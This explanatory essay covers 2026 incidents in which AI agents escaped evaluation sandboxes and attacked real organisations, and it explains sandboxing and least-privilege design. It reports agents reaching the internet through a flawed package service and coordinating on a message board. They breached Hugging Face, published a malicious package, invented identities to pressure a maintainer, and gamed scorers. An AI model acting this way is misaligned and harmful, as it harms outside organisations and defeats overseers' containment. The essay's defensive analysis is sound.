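OpenAI's test of July 2026 did much more damage to other people's systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is told about a weakness in a piece of software and has to build a working attack on it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do.

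OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without direct access to the internet. Agents could install software from an internal package service, which fetched it from outside. They used this service to contact each other and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by using credentials its users had exposed online and exploiting flaws in the platform's own systems.

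OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data and put parts of it on public pages. They also misused a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's sandbox at the cloud provider Modal. The investigation found no sign that either company's own platform had been compromised, and no effect on OpenAI's customer data.

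Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board in the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) overstates the number of agents on the board, putting it in the thousands. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), a Brazilian report from November, still gives the original figures.

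### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness named in the task could not be used in an attack. The test's makers had not intended this. In OpenAI's trials, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

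OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little use for an answer key. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped other test runs stored on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it.

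As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore unnecessary even for cheating.

The two accounts overlap, since on 8 July agents were already asking for Hugging Face material about the tests, and a record of someone else's run could have shown both a solution and the scorer's response. Wijk and colleagues' account seems better because it explains why agents that already had the flags went on to attack another company. But the researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI models they describe as often unreliable to read much of this material. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked, although the fakes the researchers saw were small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the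 report, but the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The scoring may have encouraged the agents to cheat. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring system and found that an agent caught cheating scored no worse than one that admitted failure. An agent with an impossible task therefore could not lower its score by cheating.

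Most agents that could join the attack did. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they expected the results to help the other agents on the board.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had known for weeks that something was wrong with the package service. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes there, starting with a request for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

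On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls worked as intended and blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package service, which had its own outside access and was the only service that could get past the controls. Unlike o1-preview, these agents tested the outer barrier.

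Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert, this time about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, led staff to investigate. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

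OpenAI began shutting the test down on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model five days later. It removed the package service from the research environment. Under its new rules, risky code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions. Automatic monitors now check agents' reasoning and actions in a growing share of its research, and severe alerts go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

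OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But staff had received alerts in June and early July and did not keep the tests stopped, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models, because it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. During part of its training, the research model increasingly tried to probe the surrounding computer system. Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

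The problem continued after these changes. Financiarul reports that in late September OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns, and that it suspended training of its most advanced systems. The outlet also cites Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government agencies. That figure is hard to compare with the developers' own figures, some of which count organisations, while others count runs or single actions.

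### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against made-up companies, in environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. They were told in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The models ran without the filters and monitoring Anthropic uses for released models, though they had received their usual safety training.

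In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name on the internet. It broke in and got credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

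Nobody noticed these breaches at the time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time of its announcement had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not alert Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, adds a fourth breach to the first count, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The original search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a usable rate of misbehaviour,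 because the first search was incomplete and Anthropic does not say how many of those runs actually had an open connection.

Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It argues that the models had been told they were in a simulation and reasonably treated what they found as part of it. This explanation best fits the internal test model, since it stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because early in its run Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

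The argument is weakest for Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic says that models which did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. A clearer prompt might have prevented all of these breaches, as Anthropic suggests, but the other two runs remain unexplained.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that the company temporarily halted some training. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator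 METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

### Open access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, both to see what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break through to them.

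The agents had to attack a simulated network and find, for example, a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding assistants would run them. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

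The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days because the institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

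Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to think they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so these mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because the institute had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer controls on what agents can contact, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

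### More access, or more capable agents

These cases did more harm than those up to 2024, or came closer to doing harm. The agents could reach other people's systems, but they were also better at hacking, and the developers had switched off safeguards in the three hacking tests.

| Case | How agents reached the internet | Skill they used | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Outgoing connections from training servers | Ordinary command-line work, as far as is known | Probably the firewall's alerts |
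| OpenAI | Flaws in the package service | Finding unknown weaknesses and working together | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | Mostly basic, well-known attacks | PyPI removed the package, and one model stopped |
| AISI | A connection left open on purpose | Inventing identities and deceiving people | People refused the code, and staff stopped the runs |

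Anthropic's cases are the best evidence that internet access matters. Its models broke into systems through weak passwords and unprotected pages, without needing to find any complex weakness. o1-preview could solve some high-school hacking challenges, so a model from 2024 might have managed one of the simpler break-ins with the same open connection. Such a model would probably have given up before matching what Mythos 5 did to publish its package. Mythos 5 needed an account, so it looked for a free phone number, tried and failed to get money for one, and finally found an e-mail provider that did not ask for a number.

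The attack on Hugging Face shows why access and ability are hard to separate. OpenAI had not given its agents an open connection, but they got one by finding previously unknown flaws, whereas o1-preview had needed somebody to leave an interface open. The agents' ability therefore raised more than one of the probabilities in the five-step account of harm.

Safeguards also made a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and found that attempts to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. Even if the result holds, a hundredfold fall from 700 agents would leave seven, and in July a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. ROME's case is different because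 its developers don't describe switching off any safeguards.

AISI's runs come closest to a controlled comparison because all seven models had an open connection. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. So an open connection was not enough to produce the behaviour, and the choice of model seems to have mattered a good deal. However, the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

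None of the developers has published a comparison of the same model attempting the same tasks with and without a route to the internet. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised more detail. That result would be evidence about the models only if many of the agents had an open connection and a task hard enough to give them a reason to use it.

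## How sandboxes and limited permissions work

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandbox through a package service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. Security researchers had described this kind of weakness by the early 1970s, when several people often shared one computer and ran programs they had not written and could not check.

### Confinement

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can restrict the program's access to the data it needs, but the program might still pass that data to its owner. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

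Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the program owner's folder. Others use things that people don't usually think of as messages. If the owner receives a copy of each bill, the program can hide information in the amount. A bill that can take any of 1,000 values carries up to about 10 bits, so 26 bills could carry a 256-bit secret key. A program can also alternate between heavy computing and idling, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because it was never intended to carry information.

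A program that keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program cannot leak information, but it can do very little, because even opening a file means calling the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. OpenAI's package service was not confined, and it was too flawed to be trusted. Agents left each other notes there, using what Lampson called a storage channel.

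Lampson argued that an operating system could be trusted to keep a program from leaking data if its designers listed and blocked every channel the program could use. He doubted there was a rigorous way to find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

His problem was about information getting out. An agent can also delete files, fill a disk or attack another computer, so its developers have to control what it changes as well as what it reveals.

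### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing such controls. The best known is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even to programs that nobody suspects. Under this rule, GenProg's programs could not have deleted the answer files. The rule also shortens investigations. If a file disappears and only three programs could have deleted it, an investigator has only those three to check.

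Another principle is to block all access by default and list only what is allowed. If a developer forgets to list a folder that a script needs, the script fails and somebody soon notices. If the developer instead lists what is forbidden and forgets a folder, everything appears to work, but the folder stays accessible. The open management interface that o1-preview found was likewise a mistake that caused no visible failure.

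Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because information could pass between users through each one. They recommended that important barriers require two separate keys, so that a single accident or deception would not be enough to open them. OpenAI's new rule that risky code must run behind two independent layers of network restrictions follows similar reasoning.

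"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" offered its design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The paper also pointed out that security is hard to prove because designers have to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

### The 2017 proposals for AI

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) applied ideas from computer security to containing future AI systems with at least human-level general ability, which might falsify test results or hack their way onto the internet. They saw containment as a way to test such systems while researchers worked on making them safe, and did not expect it to hold a dangerous system forever.

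Their guidelines divide containment into three levels, according to how much trouble researchers will accept:

- Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for example by having outside supervisors watch the system in real time and testing them with drills.
- Heavy containment is meant for a system far more intelligent than people. It might restrict the system to answering a few yes-or-no questions, with the answers shuffled so that it cannot use them to manipulate anyone.

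By this standard, most of the sandboxes that developers use for agents today are light containment.

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major virtualisation or sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They therefore recommended combining several different kinds of barrier. If each of three barriers has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. If any flaw would instead be in software that all three barriers depend on, the chance is still 1 in 10.

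The guidelines also call for tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when they detect something suspicious. A tripwire might check for code running where it should not, or for signs in the system's reasoning that it plans to deceive its developers. In 2017 it was too early to design tripwires for reasoning, because nobody knew how such systems would think. Today's language models write much of their reasoning in words, and OpenAI now uses monitors to check some of it.

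Babcock and colleagues wanted tripwires placed where the system could not study them or switch them off. They also worried that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms. OpenAI staff made a related mistake in June 2026, when they traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue, although that alarm was real.

### Following a script through the checks

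Suppose an agent writes a script called experiment.py and sends it to the harness to run. The script can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file, start another process or send data, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Many of the checks work by intercepting these calls.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for code that agents run. The sandbox refuses some system calls, which keeps a script away from parts of the kernel it does not need. It also counts the calls that start new processes and returns an error for any call past the script's limit, which keeps processes from multiplying out of control.

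The kernel enforces many of these rules, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat them. A script can also get past a check by presenting a harmless network address, then swapping in another after the sandbox approves it but before the kernel reads it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address and using that copy for both the check and the connection. Rules based on a program's name are weaker. A ban on curl, a common download tool, fails if the script renames curl or contains its own download code.

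The developer lists the folders that the script may read and those it may change, and the sandbox blocks access to the rest. This protects private documents and the keys used to log in to other computers. The usual mistake is to allow too much, since a script with permission to change a whole project folder can delete the project.

Sandlock can also hold a script's changes in a separate layer until the script finishes. A person or the surrounding program then keeps or discards them.

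Memory and disk quotas stop a faulty script from taking resources that other programs need. Sandlock adds up the memory a script asks for and ends the process if the total exceeds a limit. This may stop a harmless program that reserves much more memory than it uses. Wang and Zheng consider the limit sufficient for buggy code, but recommend the kernel's own controls against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory. A disk quota covers only the storage it was set for, so a script with access to a second disk or a cloud account can keep writing there.

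A time limit works only if the script it limits cannot change it. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the principle with a computer that protects users from each other by restricting each program to its own range of memory. A privileged program called the supervisor sets the ranges and records them in memory that the same restriction keeps other programs from reaching.

The agent can change a time limit written in experiment.py, because it is supposed to edit that file. The harness should instead measure the time from outside the script and stop the script when the limit is reached. It must also stop every process the script has started, which is easier when they are all in one container.

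Logs belong outside the sandbox because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a clever attacker could undo records of tampering stored inside a computer.

Sandboxes often control outgoing network traffic (egress) through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. A script in the sandbox has no other way to reach the network. But if an approved site lets anyone upload files, a script allowed to download software from it may also be able to send stolen data there.

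Sandlock can limit a script's web access to particular pages and kinds of request, so that the script can fetch a file but not upload one. For encrypted web traffic, this works only if the developer installs a certificate that lets the sandbox read the requests. Without it, the sandbox can check where the traffic goes but not what the requests contain.

A script with a password or access key has the same rights as the credential's owner, so credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works in the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. To send changes to GitHub, a site for sharing code, the agent uses a limited credential to contact a proxy. The proxy checks that the changes are going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project, and only then adds the real access token.

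Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation that credentials which never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether by a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents their theft, but the agent can still use the access that the proxy provides, for instance to send harmful code to the permitted branch.

If the script needs something outside these limits, the harness can ask a person for approval. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. But people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles addresses this problem by requiring protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

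With a sandbox, Claude Code can run commands freely within set limits and ask for permission only when a command would go beyond them. Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. Fewer requests should make each one easier to take seriously, but the figure does not show whether people caught more of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic has since built a mode that automates some approvals, but acknowledges that it will sometimes miss a dangerous action, as any probabilistic defence does.

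### The AI Scientist's runs with limits in place

These checks would have changed the AI Scientist's runs in different ways. The numbers here are invented, but the behaviour is the same.

Suppose an experiment has 10,000 steps and saves 100 megabytes after each one. It would write a terabyte in total, but with a storage quota of 50 gigabytes, every save after the 500th would fail. The harness would then send the error to Aider, the coding assistant, which might sensibly change the script to save less often. Aider might also delete earlier results to make room, so the harness should copy anything worth keeping to a place the script cannot change.

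A script that relaunches itself needs a different limit, a cap on how many processes can run at once. If the number of processes doubles every minute, one becomes 64 after six minutes and 1,024 after ten. A cap of 64 stops the growth at six minutes. Each copy of the AI Scientist's script started only one more, so at one a minute they would reach the cap after 63 minutes. In both cases the cap protects the rest of the computer but may leave 64 processes running, so something else still has to stop them.

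If the harness keeps its own two-hour limit, it stops the script on time even when the agent has changed the limit in the file to four hours. But the AI Scientist's harness allowed four further attempts, so an agent that kept raising the limit in the file, to no effect, could waste another eight hours. A time limit on the whole project, rather than on each run, would prevent this.

The same limits apply to unfamiliar libraries. If the script cannot read the developer's keys or contact an unknown address, neither can a library it imports, unless the library exploits a flaw in the sandbox.

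### What a sandbox shares with its host

How reliable these limits are depends partly on what separates the script from the rest of the computer. A process sandbox restricts an ordinary program on the host, the computer that runs it. Containers and virtual machines, which appeared in several of the cases, separate the script from the host more fully. Developers can also air-gap the whole experiment by putting it on a network with no physical connection to any other.

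| Type | Shared with the host or outside world | Reported start-up time | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel and any permitted files | About 6 milliseconds for Sandlock | Uses software already on the computer, but somebody must list the permitted folders |
| Container | The host's kernel and any folders connected to it | About 300 milliseconds for Docker | Easy to copy and repeat, once somebody has prepared its software |
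| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that manages virtual machines | About 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a stripped-down type | Needs its own operating system, and sharing files can be awkward |
| Physically separate network | People, and any storage devices they carry across | None reported | Needs dedicated computers, and somebody must bring in software and take out results |

Wang and Zheng report these start-up times, but their published experiments cover only Sandlock and Docker, a widely used container system, so the Firecracker figure is only a rough guide. An ordinary virtual machine with a full operating system usually takes longer to start.

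A script could escape from a process sandbox or a container through a flaw in the shared kernel. To escape from a virtual machine, it would normally have to exploit the software that manages the machine. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, therefore considers containers weaker than small virtual machines. He is more cautious about ranking process sandboxes, such as Seatbelt in Apple's macOS, because the comparison depends on the kind of attack the developer expects.

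Most machine-learning experiments need graphics processors, which complicate the choice of sandbox. Babcock and colleagues point out that the drivers for these processors are complex and need low-level access to the hardware. Giving a sandbox direct use of a graphics processor may therefore weaken the separation the sandbox was supposed to provide.

Stronger separation can also slow an agent down. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database program, on one workstation. It handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In Docker it ran at about 76 per cent of its speed without a sandbox. When Sandlock checked each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for a language model to reply.

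These results are preliminary and come from Sandlock's own makers. The start-up comparison also somewhat overstates Sandlock's advantage, because a developer doesn't have to start a new Docker container for each command. If an agent runs 40 short commands a minute, starting a container for each takes 12 seconds of every minute, compared with a quarter of a second for Sandlock. The developer can instead run all 40 in one container, though files left by one command then remain available to the next.

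A physical gap is the best way to protect other people's computers from an agent that might attack them, but it doesn't protect anything on the agent's side. Babcock and colleagues note that a disconnected system can still interfere with its tests, its monitors and the hardware it runs on. GenProg could have deleted the answer files just as easily on a computer with no network.

An air gap would also have stopped the AI Scientist from working as built, because it sent prompts to commercial language models over the internet. Its developers would have needed a model that ran on their own computers and a stored copy of the research papers that the system searched.

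### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can change files in its working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy. The same rules apply to any program that its commands start. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces both the file and network restrictions.

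Anthropic argues that limits on network access and limits on file access depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out any secret key it could read, and an agent that could change system files might remove the network restrictions. Anthropic was mainly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. But the same limits apply if the agent comes up with the harmful action by itself.

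In 2025 Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". That was too strong, because the agent could still damage the project it was working on or send its contents to an approved site. By May 2026 the company was more careful, writing that containment had taken more of its engineering effort than any other defence and had produced many of the most surprising security failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some of these failures occurred through permitted outbound connections and led the company to revise its designs.

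Anthropic also uses different barriers for different products. Its claude.ai website runs code in gVisor, which places a second, simplified kernel between a program and the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng say that gVisor improves isolation but can slow programs down, and that some software does not work properly with it.

The research agent in *AutoResearchClaw* does much the same job as the AI Scientist, but the system divides each experiment into phases. The container has network access while the agent installs software and then while it downloads data. The harness cuts the connection before the experiment runs, so the script cannot send its results elsewhere or download somebody else's. This fits least privilege well, since the agent loses the permission once it no longer needs it, but any code that runs during the first two phases can still use the network.

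AutoResearchClaw also reports every measurement through a harness that the experiment can read but not change. This guards against the kind of tampering seen in Eurisko, where rule H59 altered the records behind its own rating. But the harness cannot check whether the experiment is sound. If a script accidentally leaked the answers to the model, it would still get a high score, and the harness would record that score.

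A user can let AutoResearchClaw run alone, approve every stage or choose something in between. Its designers compared seven such arrangements on ten research topics and found that reviewing a few important decisions produced better papers than reviewing every stage or none. Nobody has shown that those checkpoints are also the best places to catch dangerous behaviour.

Sandlock lets a developer split a task into stages with different permissions. Its makers were concerned about agents that can read both private data and text from strangers, and can also send messages out. If a stranger's text contains instructions and such an agent follows them, it could send the stranger the private data. With Sandlock, one stage without network access might read the private data and pass a summary to another stage that can go online but cannot open the original files.

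Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right actions, and it passed all ten. The checks, which included reading a forbidden file and starting too many processes, are useful tests of ordinary mistakes but much milder than a determined attack. Even with the work divided into stages, an attacker who takes over one stage can still pass misleading text to the next. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock for running hostile code on computers that several customers share.

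Many people who use coding agents have none of these protections. Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used such agents, fewer than 40 per cent ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents mainly through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and his university, and he treats the result as an informal signal. Respondents reported obstacles such as the work of setting up a sandbox and the difficulty of sharing files with it.

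## Do these cases justify sandboxes and limited permissions?

People who run agents without a sandbox often have a practical reason, since setting one up takes work. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee all the off-specification behaviour of a system.
2. How much harm this behaviour does depends on the system's reach.
3. Developers can restrict that reach at an acceptable cost.
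4. The restrictions hold even when the objective is wrong.

If all four are true, developers should restrict a system's reach before they run it, without waiting to see how it behaves.

A few people have concluded from actual cases that sandboxes and limited permissions are justified. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing after their AI Scientist relaunched its script and took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Fudzilla's *AI code writer extends its run time*, a news story about the same incidents, concluded that nobody should let an AI system run by itself outside an isolated environment. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tightened their network rules after July 2026.

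Others support containment for different reasons. Babcock and colleagues argued mainly from the goals they expected future AI systems to develop and from known flaws in security software. Dharna and colleagues know the cases well, but they put more emphasis on better oversight and on systems that learn the intent behind a task as well as its literal wording.

### Correcting the objective instead

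In most of the early cases, developers solved the problem by correcting the test or the reward. Peter Whidden, for example, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated flowers and water kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map. If such small corrections are enough, developers might do better to work on their objectives than on sandboxes.

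But Whidden made his correction after seeing the behaviour, as nearly all the others did. Some corrections also led straight to another exploit, as with Peter Krcah's jumping creatures and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. A further example from Dharna and colleagues is doubtful. They write that the StarCraft agents learned to hand their units to the game's built-in player after the designers had fixed the problem with regrowing shields. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places that behaviour in the first experiments, which did not use the extra rewards that had made the shields worth exploiting.

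A case from the dungeon game NetHack is better evidence. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The test recorded success in 40 per cent of the agent's attempts, far more than they had expected, but they found that the agent never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen kept changing appearance. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle, and the test counted that as a success.

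Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their algorithm found it because its rewards came from a language model's estimates of progress in the game, which led it to explore more widely. A developer who had tried the task only with the earlier algorithms would have had good reason to trust the score.

Using another AI model to do the scoring does not remove the difficulty. In a project called Rainbow Teaming, Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues automatically searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and used a second model to judge the responses. The search found prompts that led the judge to mark safe responses as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit. Dharna and colleagues expect this arms race to continue, and doubt that retraining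 a system after each exploit can reliably prevent the next.

Many of these mistakes look avoidable once somebody has explained them. Lehman and colleagues attribute this partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. They also cite a well-known result in computer science, that the only way to learn the outcome of many programs is to run them. Developers can still predict what some programs will do, but they have no general method for checking a system without running it.

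A supporter of better objectives could accept all this and still propose that developers run the system, watch it and correct whatever goes wrong, as most of the early researchers did. That is sensible, but it is safe only if the developers can tolerate whatever happens in the first run. The early researchers usually could, because their systems had so little reach. The team that trained the tokamak controller discovered the mechanical strain by straining a real reactor. They then corrected the problem by limiting the controller's permissions, taking the coils away from it instead of penalising it for using them.

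Better objectives cannot fully replace limited permissions, because an objective is no use if the system can rewrite it. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, uses a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score the results. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Comparing outputs with the correct answer was a sound approach, but the evaluator needed to keep that answer in memory that the programs could not change.

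### What harmless anecdotes can support

The claim that harm depends on reach seems to rest on a poor sample. Researchers may prefer to share harmless stories, and nearly all the systems were weak. A critic could say that these cases provide little evidence of what a strong system would do.

The reporting bias is less of a problem than it seems, because if researchers didn't publish the harmful incidents, the true history is worse than the published one and the case for restrictions is stronger.

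The weakness of the systems matters more than the limits on their access. A system cannot damage what it cannot affect, but developers control only the access they grant, and a system may obtain more. Karl Sims's creatures could not affect anything outside their simulation. In 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a package service, and they used it to get onto the internet.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that, according to OpenAI's disclosure, the flaw in the sandbox was not new, and earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The later models got further because they were more capable.

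The early cases are good evidence that a system with little reach does little harm, even when its objective is badly wrong. They are weaker support for the claim that a particular restriction will keep a strong system's reach small, because a sandbox that has held for a year may have held only against agents that stopped trying to escape.

Developers can also underestimate what a system can affect if they count only the files and networks it can access. Dharna and colleagues point out that a system that can talk to people may persuade them to act for it, whatever other restrictions it has. The agent in AISI's tests tried this when it pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

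### The price of isolation

Restrictions take away useful access as well as dangerous access. Lu and colleagues found that their loosely confined system fixed one of their mistakes and drew plots they had not thought of. AISI's tests would have been less realistic without an open connection. Some jobs are also impossible in isolation. An assistant that sorts e-mail, for example, needs access to the mailbox.

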